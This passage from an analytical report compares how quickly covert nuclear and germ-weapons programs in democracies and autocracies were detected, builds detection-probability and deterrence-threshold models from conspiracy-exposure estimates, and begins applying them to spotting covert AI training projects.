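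Around 2001, Syria began building a reactor in the desert near the Euphrates with North Korean help. It disguised the building's shape with extra walls and a false roof, and put up none of the fences and air defenses that might have drawn attention. American analysts noticed the building on satellite pictures but could not tell what it was for. In March 2007, according to later press accounts, Israeli agents copied photographs of the reactor's interior from the computer of a senior Syrian nuclear official who was visiting Vienna. Israel bombed the reactor that September, probably shortly before it could have started operating.

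The nuclear programs in Taiwan, Iran, Libya and Syria all came to light before they had produced a bomb, whereas the Soviet Union and Iraq had filled germ weapons before anyone could prove it. The type of weapon explains part of the difference. Reactors and enrichment plants take years to build and often need foreign parts, while Iraq could make germs in a converted vaccine factory. But the Soviet Union also had its own industry and a huge territory to hide things in. A state that makes most of its own equipment gives foreign intelligence fewer suppliers to recruit.

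### Does repression breed defectors?

The 2005 National Academies report called human sources the surest way to find hidden nuclear stocks. It noted that even "oppressive and secretive governments such as Iraq and North Korea" had had high-level defectors, and that a government running a covert program can never know for certain whether someone has betrayed it. But senior defectors do not always know about weapons programs. Hwang Jang-yop, North Korea's most senior defector, was an expert on the ruling ideology and had not worked on the country's weapons.

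Some people argue that repression itself produces defectors. Smithson reports that many Soviet germ-weapons scientists objected to the work but felt unable to quit. Joseph Rotblat could leave Los Alamos and say nothing, but a Soviet scientist who wanted to quit could only stay or flee to a foreign government that would ask him everything he knew.

Repression can also endanger people at the top. Middle East Quarterly lists family feuds and the family's loss of official posts among the reasons for Kamel's flight. In a personalist autocracy, where a quarrel with the ruler's son can be fatal, even a powerful insider may decide he is safer abroad.

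But defectors need a way out as well as a motive. Pasechnik had permission to travel. The CIA got Chang's wife and children out. Kamel was powerful enough to drive to Jordan with his family and a large party of followers. An ordinary engineer in a closed city had none of these advantages. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996, and the regime had him killed within days, which was also a warning to others.

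The timing of the Soviet defections is evidence against the idea that harsher repression produces more defectors. If it did, a program of this size should have had several during the Brezhnev years. Smithson knows of no high-level defector before Pasechnik, who left in the month before the Berlin Wall fell. Alibek left after the Soviet state had ceased to exist, so both men went when controls were loosening. This is only one program, and intelligence agencies may still be protecting spies who never left, but the difficulty and risk of defecting seem to have mattered more than the number of people who wanted to defect.

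Repression affects who gets out, because the people allowed to travel tend to be senior and to know more. A technician at Vector could have described one laboratory, but Pasechnik had run an institute and Alibek had access to information about the whole program. A rival government cannot count on such a person arriving in any given year, but one may be enough to prove the violation.

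## What the record shows

Individual cases both support and contradict the claim that closed states hide weapons better. Soviet intelligence learned of the Manhattan Project almost as soon as it began, while Britain and the United States had no proof of the Soviet germ-weapons program until 1989. But foreign agents penetrated Libya's nuclear program within a few years, and no insider publicly described Israel's arsenal for about two decades. A longer list of cases gives a fairer but still rough test.

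### Fourteen programs

The fourth column of the table gives the year when a foreign government or international inspectors first had good evidence of the program, not counting governments that were helping to build it. The number in parentheses is how many years the program had been running by then. Some dates are judgment calls, because few programs start on a particular day and intelligence agencies rarely publish when they learned something.

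| Program | Regime at the time | Start | First solid foreign knowledge | Public exposure | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, arms work in the Soviet Union, including poison gas | Democracy | 1922 | 1926 (4) | 1926 | A newspaper and a legislator |
| United States, atomic bomb | Democracy, soon at war | 1941 | 1941 (0) | 1945 | Spies |
| Sweden, nuclear | Democracy | 1945 | 1954 (9) | 1954 in outline, 1985 in detail | Public debate |
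| Israel, nuclear | Democracy with military censorship | 1957 | 1960 (3) | 1960 (reactor), 1986 (weapons) | American intelligence |
| India, nuclear | Democracy | About 1968 | 1974 (6) | 1974 | The first test |
| South Korea, uranium enrichment | Democracy | 2000 | 2004 (4) | 2004 | Its own declaration |
| South Africa, nuclear | Government elected by whites only | 1974 | 1977 (3) | 1977 (test site), 1993 (weapons) | A Soviet satellite |
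| Brazil, nuclear | Military rule, then civilian government from 1985 | 1979 | About 1983 (4) | 1986 | Probably American intelligence |
| Soviet Union, biological | Party-based autocracy | 1971 | 1989 (18) | 1992 | A defector |
| Iraq, biological | Personalist autocracy | 1985 | 1995 (10) | 1995 | UN inspectors, then a defector |
| Iran, uranium enrichment | Autocracy led by clerics | 1985 | 2002 (17) | 2002 | An exile group, perhaps after foreign intelligence |
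| Libya, uranium enrichment | Personalist autocracy | 1997 | About 2000 (3) | 2003 | Intelligence on its suppliers |
| Syria, reactor | Personalist autocracy | 2001 | 2007 (6) | 2007 | Stolen photographs |
| North Korea, uranium enrichment | Personalist autocracy | About 1998 | 2002 (4) | 2002 | Intelligence on its purchases |

Taiwan is missing because the CIA had an informant inside its program for years, so its discovery has no single date. Including it would make autocracies look a little easier to catch.

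The median time to detection is four years for the six democracies at the top of the table and eight for the six autocracies at the bottom. For South Africa and Brazil, which fit neither group well, detection took three and four years.

The gap between autocracies and democracies depends on which programs are included and when they are counted as starting. Iran began centrifuge research in 1985 but did not start building its plant at Natanz until about 2000. If the count starts with construction, detection took two years instead of 17, and the autocracies' median falls to five years. Leaving out the two germ-weapons programs also lowers it to five. With both changes, it is three and a half years, slightly less than the figure for democracies. There is no point in running a statistical test when one debatable date can change the result by three years.

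The type of weapon may also explain part of the gap. The Soviet and Iraqi germ weapons programs were among the slowest to come to light, and none of the democracies' programs in the table involved germ weapons, so the effect of weapon type is hard to separate from the effect of regime type.

### What the press added

In only two of the six democracies, Germany and Sweden, did newspapers, legislators or open debate give foreign governments their first solid information.

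The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having poison gas, tanks or an air force. The German army got around the ban by working secretly in the Soviet Union from the early 1920s. In 1926 the aircraft maker Junkers, which had lost money on a factory near Moscow, sent members of parliament a memorandum about its grievances. That December the Manchester Guardian reported on the cooperation, and Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, described it in parliament. The cabinet lost a confidence vote the next day.

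This is the best historical example of the process that the usual argument about democracies describes. A democracy deliberately broke a treaty, and an angry contractor, a newspaper and an opposition politician exposed it within about four years. But the cooperation continued until 1933. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) conclude in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* that Britain and France were tired of enforcing the treaty by 1927.

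Sweden's supreme commander publicly called for nuclear weapons in 1954, so Moscow could learn of the Swedish military's interest without espionage. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and by the end of the decade the government had officially limited the work to research on protecting Sweden from nuclear attack. In 1985 the engineering magazine Ny Teknik reported that scientists had gone on designing a bomb under that label until 1972. A government inquiry later rejected the charge that they had exceeded their instructions. Sweden's open politics revealed the ambition early, but the press did not describe the work until three decades later, 13 years after it had ended.

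Brazil comes closest to a natural experiment, because the country became more open while the same armed forces ran its covert nuclear program. They had started it under military rule, alongside the official civilian program. Civilians took office in March 1985, and 17 months later the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo reported that the air force had dug a shaft about 300 meters deep at a remote base, apparently for a nuclear test. The timing suggests that the new freedom helped expose the program, but the generals had already relaxed censorship in their last years in power, and American intelligence probably knew about the program before the newspaper did.

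South Africa held competitive elections, but only for its white minority, and the law restricted what newspapers could print about nuclear work. In 1977, a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet government told the United States, whose satellites confirmed the find. South Africa abandoned the site under pressure from several governments but went on to build six bombs. It dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and President F. W. de Klerk revealed them to parliament in March 1993. Foreign governments had long suspected a weapons program, but no South African journalist or legislator had proved it.

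### How well foreign intelligence does

Because the press was seldom the first to reveal covert weapons programs, detection depends largely on how well intelligence agencies judge what other countries are doing. Scholars who have checked old estimates disagree about how accurate the agencies have been.

The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount studied American estimates of countries suspected of seeking nuclear weapons. According to the journalist Geoff Koch in *Weapons grade*, Montgomery looked at 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, and found that the United States had overestimated nine. Montgomery thinks existing policy often distorts the analysis, so that warnings grow more ominous as relations worsen. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper with almost the same title as the article Montgomery and Mount later published, also puts most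 of the blame on policy.

North Korea, one of Montgomery's nine overestimates, shows how hard such cases are to classify. In 2002 American officials accused the country of secretly enriching uranium, based largely on evidence of its purchases abroad. North Korea denied it. By 2010 Montgomery considered the accusation dubious, since having some Pakistani centrifuges did not prove that the country had a developed program. That November North Korea showed the American metallurgist Siegfried Hecker a hall at its Yongbyon nuclear complex that, his hosts told him, contained 2,000 working centrifuges. International inspectors had been in the building until April 2009, before the centrifuges were there. American intelligence had been right that North Korea wanted to enrich uranium, though it may have predicted large-scale enrichment too early. The public learned where the plant was only because the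 government chose to show it to Hecker.

Alex Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Montgomery's. He spent several years in the archives comparing American, British, West German and East German estimates from the Cold War. He reports in Good Authority that American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, while the continental European agencies were wrong about half the time. He also reports that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. The two scholars may partly be counting different things. Montgomery gives each country a single verdict, whereas a count of separate estimates would include many easy ones.

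Bollfrass also found that agencies did worse on larger and more complex programs. This seems to conflict with premise 1, which holds that size makes a program easier to expose. The two claims are compatible if size makes it easier to discover that a program exists but harder to work out how far it has advanced, both of which matter for an arms agreement.

*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, comes closest to a direct test of regime type. Miller took close to 200 American judgments from 1957 to 1966 about whether particular countries intended to build nuclear weapons, and checked them against what happened. Nearly 80 percent were correct. Accuracy rose from about half for judgments made in 1957 and 1958 to more than 85 percent for those from 1960 on, which he attributes to analysts learning from their early mistakes.

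The study's online appendix compares accuracy across countries to test whether democracies are easier to judge. It controls for alliances, rivalries, nuclear energy programs and other factors. Whether a country was a democracy made no measurable difference. Judgments about strong autocracies were about 11 percentage points more accurate, though that result is only marginally significant. Neither finding is strong evidence about concealment. Many of the autocracies were Soviet allies such as Poland and Romania, for which "no" was a safe answer. The judgments were also about intentions, which an agency can get right without finding a hidden plant. Still, if open politics made a country's nuclear plans much easier to judge, the comparison should have shown some sign of it.

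### What inspections found

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the record of three kinds of nuclear agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American and Soviet (later Russian) limits on their arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system for each kind has had no known major failure. These systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating and detected all of them.

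Weaker inspection systems did much worse. International inspectors used to concentrate on nuclear plants that states had declared, and they repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, and the shock persuaded governments to strengthen the system. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) similarly separates secret production from the diversion of declared material, which it concludes safeguards should be able to catch.

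In February 2004 South Korea adopted the strengthened inspection system, which requires wider declarations and gives inspectors more access. That August the government reported that scientists at a state laboratory had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000, and said they had acted without its knowledge. It also disclosed that scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982. Inspectors already had some grounds for suspicion because samples they took in 1997 contained traces of plutonium.

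The amounts were far too small for a weapon, which makes this the least serious case in the table, but it is still evidence about openness. The 1982 experiment stayed secret through about five years of dictatorship and then 17 years of democracy, with a free press and an active opposition. It came out when the government had to make a fuller declaration and could expect inspectors to check it.

### Programs that nobody found

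Baker can count only the failures that somebody eventually discovered, and every list of covert programs has the same defect.

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, tried to list every plant built since 1939 to enrich uranium or to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. They searched public sources on all 69 countries that had operated a research reactor, and required at least two independent sources for each plant. They found 241 plants in 31 countries, including both democracies and dictatorships. Twenty-one of these countries (68 percent) had built at least one plant in secret. Countries that want a bomb therefore normally start in secret, whatever their political system.

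The dataset records whether a plant began in secret but not when outsiders found it, so it cannot by itself show which regimes hid their plants longest. It also omits any plant that is still secret, since such a plant could not have met the two-source rule. Fuhrmann and Tkach acknowledge this and suspect that any missing plants are mostly recent ones, perhaps in Iran.

If closed states are better at hiding programs, more of their programs will be missing from the data, and these states will look easier to catch than they are. The effect could be large. If the six autocracies in the table, or others like them, had run four more programs that nobody found, counting those four as longer than any known case would raise the autocracies' median from eight years to more than 17.

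Some cases are probably missing from the record. Romania secretly separated a small quantity of plutonium in 1985, under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. Inspectors learned of it in 1992 because the government that replaced his told them. The Soviet, Iraqi and Libyan regimes have also fallen, giving outsiders at least some access to their records and former staff, but the Chinese and North Korean regimes are still in power. Democracies may have undiscovered programs too, but they declassify old files and their retired officials write memoirs, so fewer should stay hidden permanently.

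### Where intelligence agencies look

Detection also depends on who is watching. *Regime type and US response to nuclear weapons programs* (Shymanska, 2018) notes that the United States imposed serious sanctions on Iran, Iraq and Libya but not on India, Pakistan or Israel. Sanctions are not the same as surveillance, but a government tends to spy most on the countries that worry it most. In Miller's data, American analysts were about 25 percentage points less likely to miss a nuclear ambition when the country was an adversary. That could reflect closer attention or a readiness to assume the worst.

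Hostility and regime type do not match perfectly. Early American spy satellites photographed nuclear sites in India and Israel as well as in China and North Korea. Intelligence agencies also perform differently against equally closed states. Jackson writes in *Book Review Roundtable* that the historian Vince Houghton argues American intelligence succeeded against Nazi Germany's nuclear program and failed against Stalin's because only the first effort was highly centralized. Even if he is wrong about the cause, the regimes' secrecy can hardly explain the difference.

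On the whole, though, this extra attention shortens the time to detection for hostile closed states. If American agencies had watched Sweden as closely as they watched Iraq, they would probably have learned the details of its bomb research sooner. Most of the surviving evidence is also American. What Soviet and Chinese intelligence knew about programs in democracies is still largely secret, so some of the dates for democracies in the table are probably too late. Both biases make democracies look better at hiding weapons, compared with autocracies, than they are.

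Trying to correct for this makes sense when the question is what openness does by itself, but not when the question is whether the United States would catch China, because the United States would in fact be watching China closely.

### Who starts programs

The table includes only governments that decided to start a program. Koch and colleagues conclude from four violations of arms agreements that authoritarian regimes are more likely to cheat. Three of the four violators were authoritarian, and the fourth was democratic Germany in the 1920s. They concede that critics could call the sample skewed because every case is a violation. Without governments that kept their promises, the sample cannot show how often either kind of regime cheats.

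*Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012) avoids this problem by including countries that never sought nuclear weapons. Most earlier studies had found little or no difference between democracies and dictatorships. Way and Weeks suspected this was because researchers had grouped very different dictatorships together. They scored regimes from 1946 to 1999 on eight questions about the ruler's personal power, such as whether he controlled the security forces himself, and used an existing dataset for later years. By this measure, Stalin and Mao were personalist rulers, but Khrushchev was not.

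Personalist regimes were seeking nuclear weapons in 5.4 to 7 percent of the years they were in power, depending on whose program dates one uses. For all other regimes, including democracies, the figure was 2.1 to 2.7 percent. Way and Weeks offer two reasons. A personalist ruler fears both foreign intervention and his own generals, and a bomb built by scientists protects him without strengthening an army that might overthrow him. He also has few colleagues who can veto the expense.

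Way and Weeks also examined when programs began, because personalist regimes might take longer to finish them, which would inflate those regimes' share of program years. In their basic model, a personalist regime was about two and a half times as likely as another regime to start a program in a given year. But the data included only 15 to 17 starts, and the result's statistical significance was modest in some versions of the model.

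None of this proves that democracies start fewer programs than other states, but they may be more reluctant to start forbidden ones. Way and Weeks cite research suggesting that democracies that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty keep their commitments more reliably. If fear of exposure is part of the reason, democratic leaders will tend to pursue only projects they expect to be able to hide. The democratic programs in the table would then be unusually easy to conceal, and a typical treaty violation would be discovered sooner than they were. This bias, too, would make democracies look better at keeping secrets than they are.

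The same cases suggest that detection times differ among autocracies. The four personalist regimes in the table, Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea, had a median time to detection of five years, while detection took 18 years for the Soviet Union and 17 for Iran. Two cases are very few, and Iran's figure depends on which date one chooses as the program's start. But one plausible reason is that Libya, Syria and North Korea depended on foreign help and the Soviet Union largely did not. China's industrial base is much more like the Soviet Union's than Libya's, so the quick discoveries in the table are a poor guide to how soon anyone would detect a covert Chinese program.

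## Calculating the chance of detection

There are too few historical cases to show how much insiders add to the chance of detection when satellites and inspectors are also looking. A simple calculation can still show what the insiders' contribution depends on, and when a difference between regimes would change a government's decision about whether to cheat.

### The formulas

Let N be the number of insiders and T the number of years before the program pays off. Let r be the disclosure rate, the chance per year that one insider reveals the program. A program with 2,000 insiders that runs for three years has 6,000 insider-years, and in each of them the insider stays silent with probability 1 − r. If insiders act independently, the chance that all of them stay silent throughout is 1 − r multiplied by itself NT times. For small r this is almost exactly exp(−rNT), where exp(x) means the constant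 e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The chance that at least one insider talks is therefore

1 − exp(−rNT).

Doubling the staff has the same effect as doubling the duration or the disclosure rate.

The rival also has channels that do not need an insider, such as satellites, intercepted communications and inspections. Let s be the chance that these detect the program within the same T years. (A spy inside the program is an insider, so spying counts toward r.) The rival misses the program only if both kinds of channel fail. If they fail independently, the probabilities of failure multiply, and the total detection probability is

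q = 1 − (1 − s) × exp(−rNT).

Suppose an open and a closed state run identical programs and differ only in r. The gap between their detection probabilities is then (1 − s) times the gap that insiders alone would produce. If outside channels catch half of all programs, they halve the open state's disadvantage.

A closed state lowers r by changing what insiders can expect if they talk. The philosopher Charles Pigden, quoted in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, calls a conspiracy "defectible" if insiders have little to lose and much to gain by defecting. The Soviet Union threatened defectors with death and left most insiders with nobody to tell. Talking is risky in open states too. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers it examined suffered retaliation.

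### Grimes's estimate

The best-known attempt to measure a disclosure rate comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, a paper in the journal PLOS ONE, set out to show that thousands of people could not have kept quiet about a faked Moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer. His formula is

L = 1 − exp(−tφ), with φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

L is the chance of exposure within t years, p is the chance per year that one conspirator gives the secret away, deliberately or by accident, and φ is the chance that at least one of the N conspirators does so in a given year. When N times p is small, φ nearly equals N times p, and the formula becomes the one for insiders above, with p in place of r. The two formulas differ for very large conspiracies because φ cannot exceed 1, so under Grimes's formula even a million conspirators would have at most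 a 63 percent chance of exposure in the first year.

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals. Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, a National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance program, in 2013. Peter Buxtun, a former employee of the Public Health Service, exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972. In that study, the service observed Black men with syphilis without treating them. Frederic Whitehurst, an FBI scientist, revealed in 1998 that the bureau's laboratory had been producing unsound forensic evidence. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of exposure by the time it came out, and solved for p.

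| Scandal | People counted | Years | p, per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He used the lowest figure, about four in a million, for his main results. At that rate, a fake Moon landing that involved all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95 percent chance of exposure in less than four years. A conspiracy could include only about 1,250 people if the risk of exposure were to stay below 5 percent for ten years.

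### What is wrong with the estimate

Grimes's mathematics was wrong for conspiracies whose members die off. In his graphs, the chance that the secret had come out rose for some years and then fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out the error within days in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced tφ with the sum of φ over time, and Grimes used the corrected form again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The error did not affect his results for conspiracies of constant size.

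The correction matters for weapons programs because staff who leave still remember what they did, so the number of people who know usually grows. If a program with 2,000 posts replaces a fifth of its staff each year, 3,200 people know about it after three years, and it has accumulated 7,800 insider-years instead of the 6,000 it would have without turnover. At a disclosure rate of 1 in 10,000 per insider-year, the extra insider-years raise the chance that someone talks from 45 to 54 percent.

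The data are a bigger problem than the mathematics. Grimes's figure of 30,000 people for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff. He chose high headcounts because they give the lowest p and so favor the conspirators. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, thinks the true number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. With 300 people, the same calculation gives a p of about 1 in 2,400, a hundred times Grimes's estimate.

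Selection bias pushes the estimate the other way. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only secrets that came out, and that nobody can count the secrets that were kept. Leaving those out overstates how often insiders talk. Hagen also thinks the Tuskegee secret lasted 40 years, because the doctors deceived the men from the start in 1932. Grimes counted only from 1947, when penicillin was available and the Public Health Service withheld it. Using 40 years lowers the Tuskegee estimate from 4.2 to about 2.6 per million, a small change compared with the uncertainty about headcounts.

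Hagen's most useful objection for arms control is that leaks often fail to expose a secret. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, said publicly that the company was giving the NSA access to huge amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also disclosed relevant information. The public paid little attention until Snowden produced documents. But a foreign intelligence service might have needed less persuading than American newspaper readers, and it could have learned from Klein's account where to look.

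It is also hard to say who belongs in N. Hagen reports an objection from the philosopher M. R. X. Dentith, who argues that Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst were not conspirators, since each had discovered something that other people were doing. Hagen replies that they worked for the institutions concerned. The study of 30 whistleblowing cases supports him, since at least 90 percent of its whistleblowers were employees of the organization at fault. N should therefore include colleagues who could find out about a program as well as those who work on it.

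The estimated disclosure rate depends heavily on who counts as an insider, as the Soviet germ-weapons program shows. If all of its roughly 65,000 staff were insiders for the 18 years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected, the program had one high-level defector in about 1.2 million insider-years, a rate of a little under one per million. But at the Vector institute, only 30 of 4,200 employees had official clearance to know that the work was offensive. If the same share applied across the program, there were about 460 insiders, and the rate was about one per 8,000 insider-years. One defection is too little evidence to tell which rate is closer to the truth. Anyone who applies either rate to a new program has to count its insiders the same way, because multiplying a per-employee rate by a short list of cleared scientists gives far too low a chance of detection.

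All three of Grimes's cases are American, so they offer no comparison with a closed state. His figures are best used as a rough range for r, from a few per million to a few hundred per million.

### An illustrative example

Suppose an open and a closed state each run a covert program that has 2,000 insiders and takes three years to succeed. Let r be 1 in 10,000 in the open state and 1 in 100,000 in the closed one. Both rates fall within Grimes's range, but the tenfold difference is an illustrative assumption.

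| Insiders | Outside detection (s) | Open state (q) | Closed state (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | none | 45.1% | 5.8% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 72.6% | 52.9% |
| 2,000 | 90% | 94.5% | 90.6% |
| 100 | 50% | 51.5% | 50.1% |

If only insiders can expose the program, the open state is nearly eight times as likely to be found out as the closed state, a gap of 39 percentage points. The gap shrinks to 20 points if satellites and other outside channels have a 50 percent chance of finding the program, and to 4 points if they have a 90 percent chance. With 100 insiders the gap almost vanishes, because in either country a group that small is unlikely to include anyone who talks within three years.

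The gap also closes when a program is very large, because someone will probably talk even in the closed state. At these rates and over three years, the open state's disadvantage is greatest at about 8,500 insiders. The open state has the most to gain from keeping a program small, and the 2001 reports on American biodefense research described small projects.

These detection probabilities are higher than the historical record suggests. In the earlier list of programs, the median time to detection was about four years for democracies and eight for autocracies. If the chance of detection is the same every year, those medians imply a 41 percent chance of detection within three years for a democracy and 23 percent for an autocracy. The medians are rough, and satellites have improved since the 1970s, but an s of 50 percent over three years is not a pessimistic assumption.

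### The deterrence threshold

Whether a gap of 20 points matters depends on what the government stands to gain and lose. Let V be its gain if the violation goes undetected and C its loss if the rival catches it, both compared with keeping the agreement. The expected value of cheating is

(1 − q)V − qC.

Keeping the agreement is the better choice when this is less than zero. Moving the terms that contain q to one side gives the condition

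q > V / (V + C).

If the gain is twice the loss, so that V = 2 and C = 1, the threshold is two-thirds, or 67 percent. In the example with s at 50 percent, the open state faces a 73 percent chance of detection, so it does better to comply. The closed state faces a 53 percent chance, so it does better to cheat, even under the same treaty and penalty.

Cheating is worthwhile for only the closed state when outside detection, s, is between about 39 and 65 percent. Below that range it is worthwhile for both states, and above it for neither. Better outside detection could therefore remove the closed state's advantage without any change in its politics. A heavier penalty would also deter the closed state, but with q at 53 percent, the loss C would have to rise from 1 to about 1.8.

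As C approaches zero, the threshold approaches 100 percent, so a penalty that nobody imposes has no effect, however good the detection. The Versailles Treaty had this problem by the late 1920s. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) derives a similar threshold for a state considering an attack on an alliance, and finds that deterrence works over a wider range when the attacker stands to lose more.

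Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the same reasoning to a pause in AI development. In his main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it secretly advances without being caught, and 1.0 if the other catches it in time. V is therefore 0.7 and C is 1.5, so the threshold is 32 percent. Gan makes clear that the payoffs are invented, but they show that detection can deter without being nearly certain.

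Deterrence has limits as a goal. At Gan's threshold, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, so a rival that could not survive one successful violation would want a much higher q than deterrence requires. Gan also considers a scenario in which racing is so dangerous that a country that caught the other cheating would rather keep waiting than resume its own development. Its threat to respond would then not be credible, and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating.

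### Channels that fail together

The formula for q multiplies two chances of failure, which is correct only if they are independent. But a government that is good at watching its staff is probably also good at hiding buildings from satellites.

Suppose the open state's security is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, insiders and outside channels each have a 20 percent chance of revealing the program. If it is bad, insiders have a 70 percent chance and outside channels 80 percent. The averages are 45 and 50 percent, as before. But the total chance of detection falls from 73 to 65 percent, because when one channel fails, the other tends to fail too. That is just below the threshold, so the open state would now do better to cheat.

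Insiders' decisions to talk are not independent either, because a shared belief can silence a whole workforce at once. Soviet officers, for example, told scientists at the military institutes that the United States was breaking the germ-weapons treaty. Suppose r in the open state is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 19 in 100,000. The average is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance that someone talks falls from 45 to 37 percent. The higher r raises that chance by less than the lower r reduces it, because a second or third disclosure hardly matters once the rival has had the first.

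Detection methods that do not need the suspect's cooperation help limit this problem. Baker and colleagues note that national intelligence work may succeed without it, whereas an interview program needs it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* likewise treats each country's own intelligence gathering as a backup to the treaty inspectors' work.

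The formula can also understate the chance of detection because it counts only violations that a single channel could prove by itself. Two pieces of weak evidence from separate channels can be convincing in combination. For example, American analysts understood their satellite pictures of Sverdlovsk only after human sources had told them what to look for.

### Suspicion and proof

Much of what insiders disclose is too weak as evidence for a rival to act on. If only half of disclosures are convincing, the effective disclosure rate is half of r. In the example with s at 50 percent, the open state's total falls from 73 to 63 percent, again below the threshold.

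Violations also vary in severity. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which models an AI agreement enforced partly by special chips, treats cheating as all-or-nothing but acknowledges that this is a simplification. A state might refuse one inspection, or do some private research into defeating the chips, without carrying out a forbidden training run in a secret data center. Estimates for covert AI projects depend heavily on the standard of proof. AI Futures Project, which says it is substantially uncertain about such projects, estimates in *Plan A* that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence".

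A rival could lower its standard and act on suspicion, but then it would sometimes punish a state that had done nothing wrong. This weakens deterrence, because compliance no longer guarantees safety. If an innocent state faces a chance f of punishment, the threshold rises to

(V + fC) / (V + C).

With V = 2, C = 1 and f = 25 percent, it is 75 percent, slightly more than the open state's 73 percent. Unconvincing accusations also make true ones easier to dismiss, as the United States found after its "yellow rain" charges.

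### Detection in time

A rival needs time to respond after it detects a violation. Gan cites a 1989 US government assessment of how to verify START, the treaty then under negotiation to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. The assessment distinguished between collecting information, judging how much the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. The United States collected good evidence about Sverdlovsk within a year of the accident but did not get proof of the wider program for another decade.

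If outside channels detect a program at a steady rate of m per year, and the rival needs d years to respond, the formula becomes

q = 1 − exp(−(rN + m)(T − d)).

An s of 50 percent over three years corresponds to an m of about 0.23. If the response takes one year, the useful chance of detection falls from 73 to 58 percent for the open state and from 53 to 39 percent for the closed state. Both reduced figures are below 67 percent, so a slow response can undo deterrence in both kinds of state.

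The time available to respond can also shrink while an agreement is in force. In Gan's main example, at the start of a pause, the leading country has 12 months to respond to a secret advance. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the faster it catches up. After two years, the leader has less than six months to respond, and the same monitoring's chance of timely detection has fallen from 32 percent to about 17 percent.

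Hagen, drawing on the philosopher David Coady, similarly argues that conspiracies in general often need secrecy only until they achieve their purpose. Insiders who talk after that add to the historical record but do not increase q.

### What leaders believe

A leader deciding whether to cheat acts on his own estimate of q, which may be wrong. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model nuclear secrecy as a race between technologies for hiding a program and technologies for finding it. In their account, a government becomes more willing to try concealment when it thinks the hiding technologies are pulling ahead. They expect AI to make that harder to judge, because nobody knows how quickly it will improve either side's tools.

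Leaders of open states may overestimate r because they often read secrets in the newspaper, though most of those leaks concern matters that officials are willing to discuss. Dictators see few leaks and may conclude that their secrets are safe. Neither gets any warning of successful spies. Taiwan's deputy director of nuclear research was a CIA informant for years before he left, and American officials did not realize during World War II how much Soviet spies were learning about the atomic bomb.

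Suppose outside channels have a 90 percent chance of finding the closed state's program, but its leader thinks the chance is 50 percent. He estimates q at 53 percent and goes ahead, although the true figure is 91 percent. The rival will probably catch him but has failed to deter him. The rival could try to correct his estimate by showing him what its satellites and agents can find, but he might then learn what to hide, as India did after American officials confronted it in 1995.

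## Covert AI training: which signs depend on the regime

In the worked example, the closed state's advantage disappeared once satellites and other outside channels had about a 65 percent chance of finding its program. Premise 5 holds that these channels will not detect programs reliably enough to remove that advantage. No government has yet signed an agreement that limits AI training, so there are no violations to study. But researchers using public sources and modest budgets have spent several years looking for AI data centers and smuggled chips, and a government with its own spy satellites should be able to do at least as well.

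### What a project leaves behind

The table sorts the signs of a large training project by how much each depends on the openness of the state under suspicion.

| Sign | Who holds the evidence | Dependence on openness |
|---|---|---|
| Building and air quality permits | Local governments | High |
| Utility filings | Power and water companies, regulators | High |
| Company accounts and announcements | Companies, stock exchanges | High |
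| Court records and local reporting | Courts, newspapers, residents | High |
| Procurement notices | Universities, armies and other public buyers | Medium, since closed states publish some |
| Satellite and thermal images | Satellite operators | Low |
| Chip sales and customs records | Chipmakers and other countries | Low for imported chips, high for domestic ones |
| Hacked files and intercepted messages | Foreign intelligence agencies | Low |

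The signs in the last three rows should work against any regime. But in practice analysts combine them with the others, and they know much less without permits and local newspapers.

### Finding American sites

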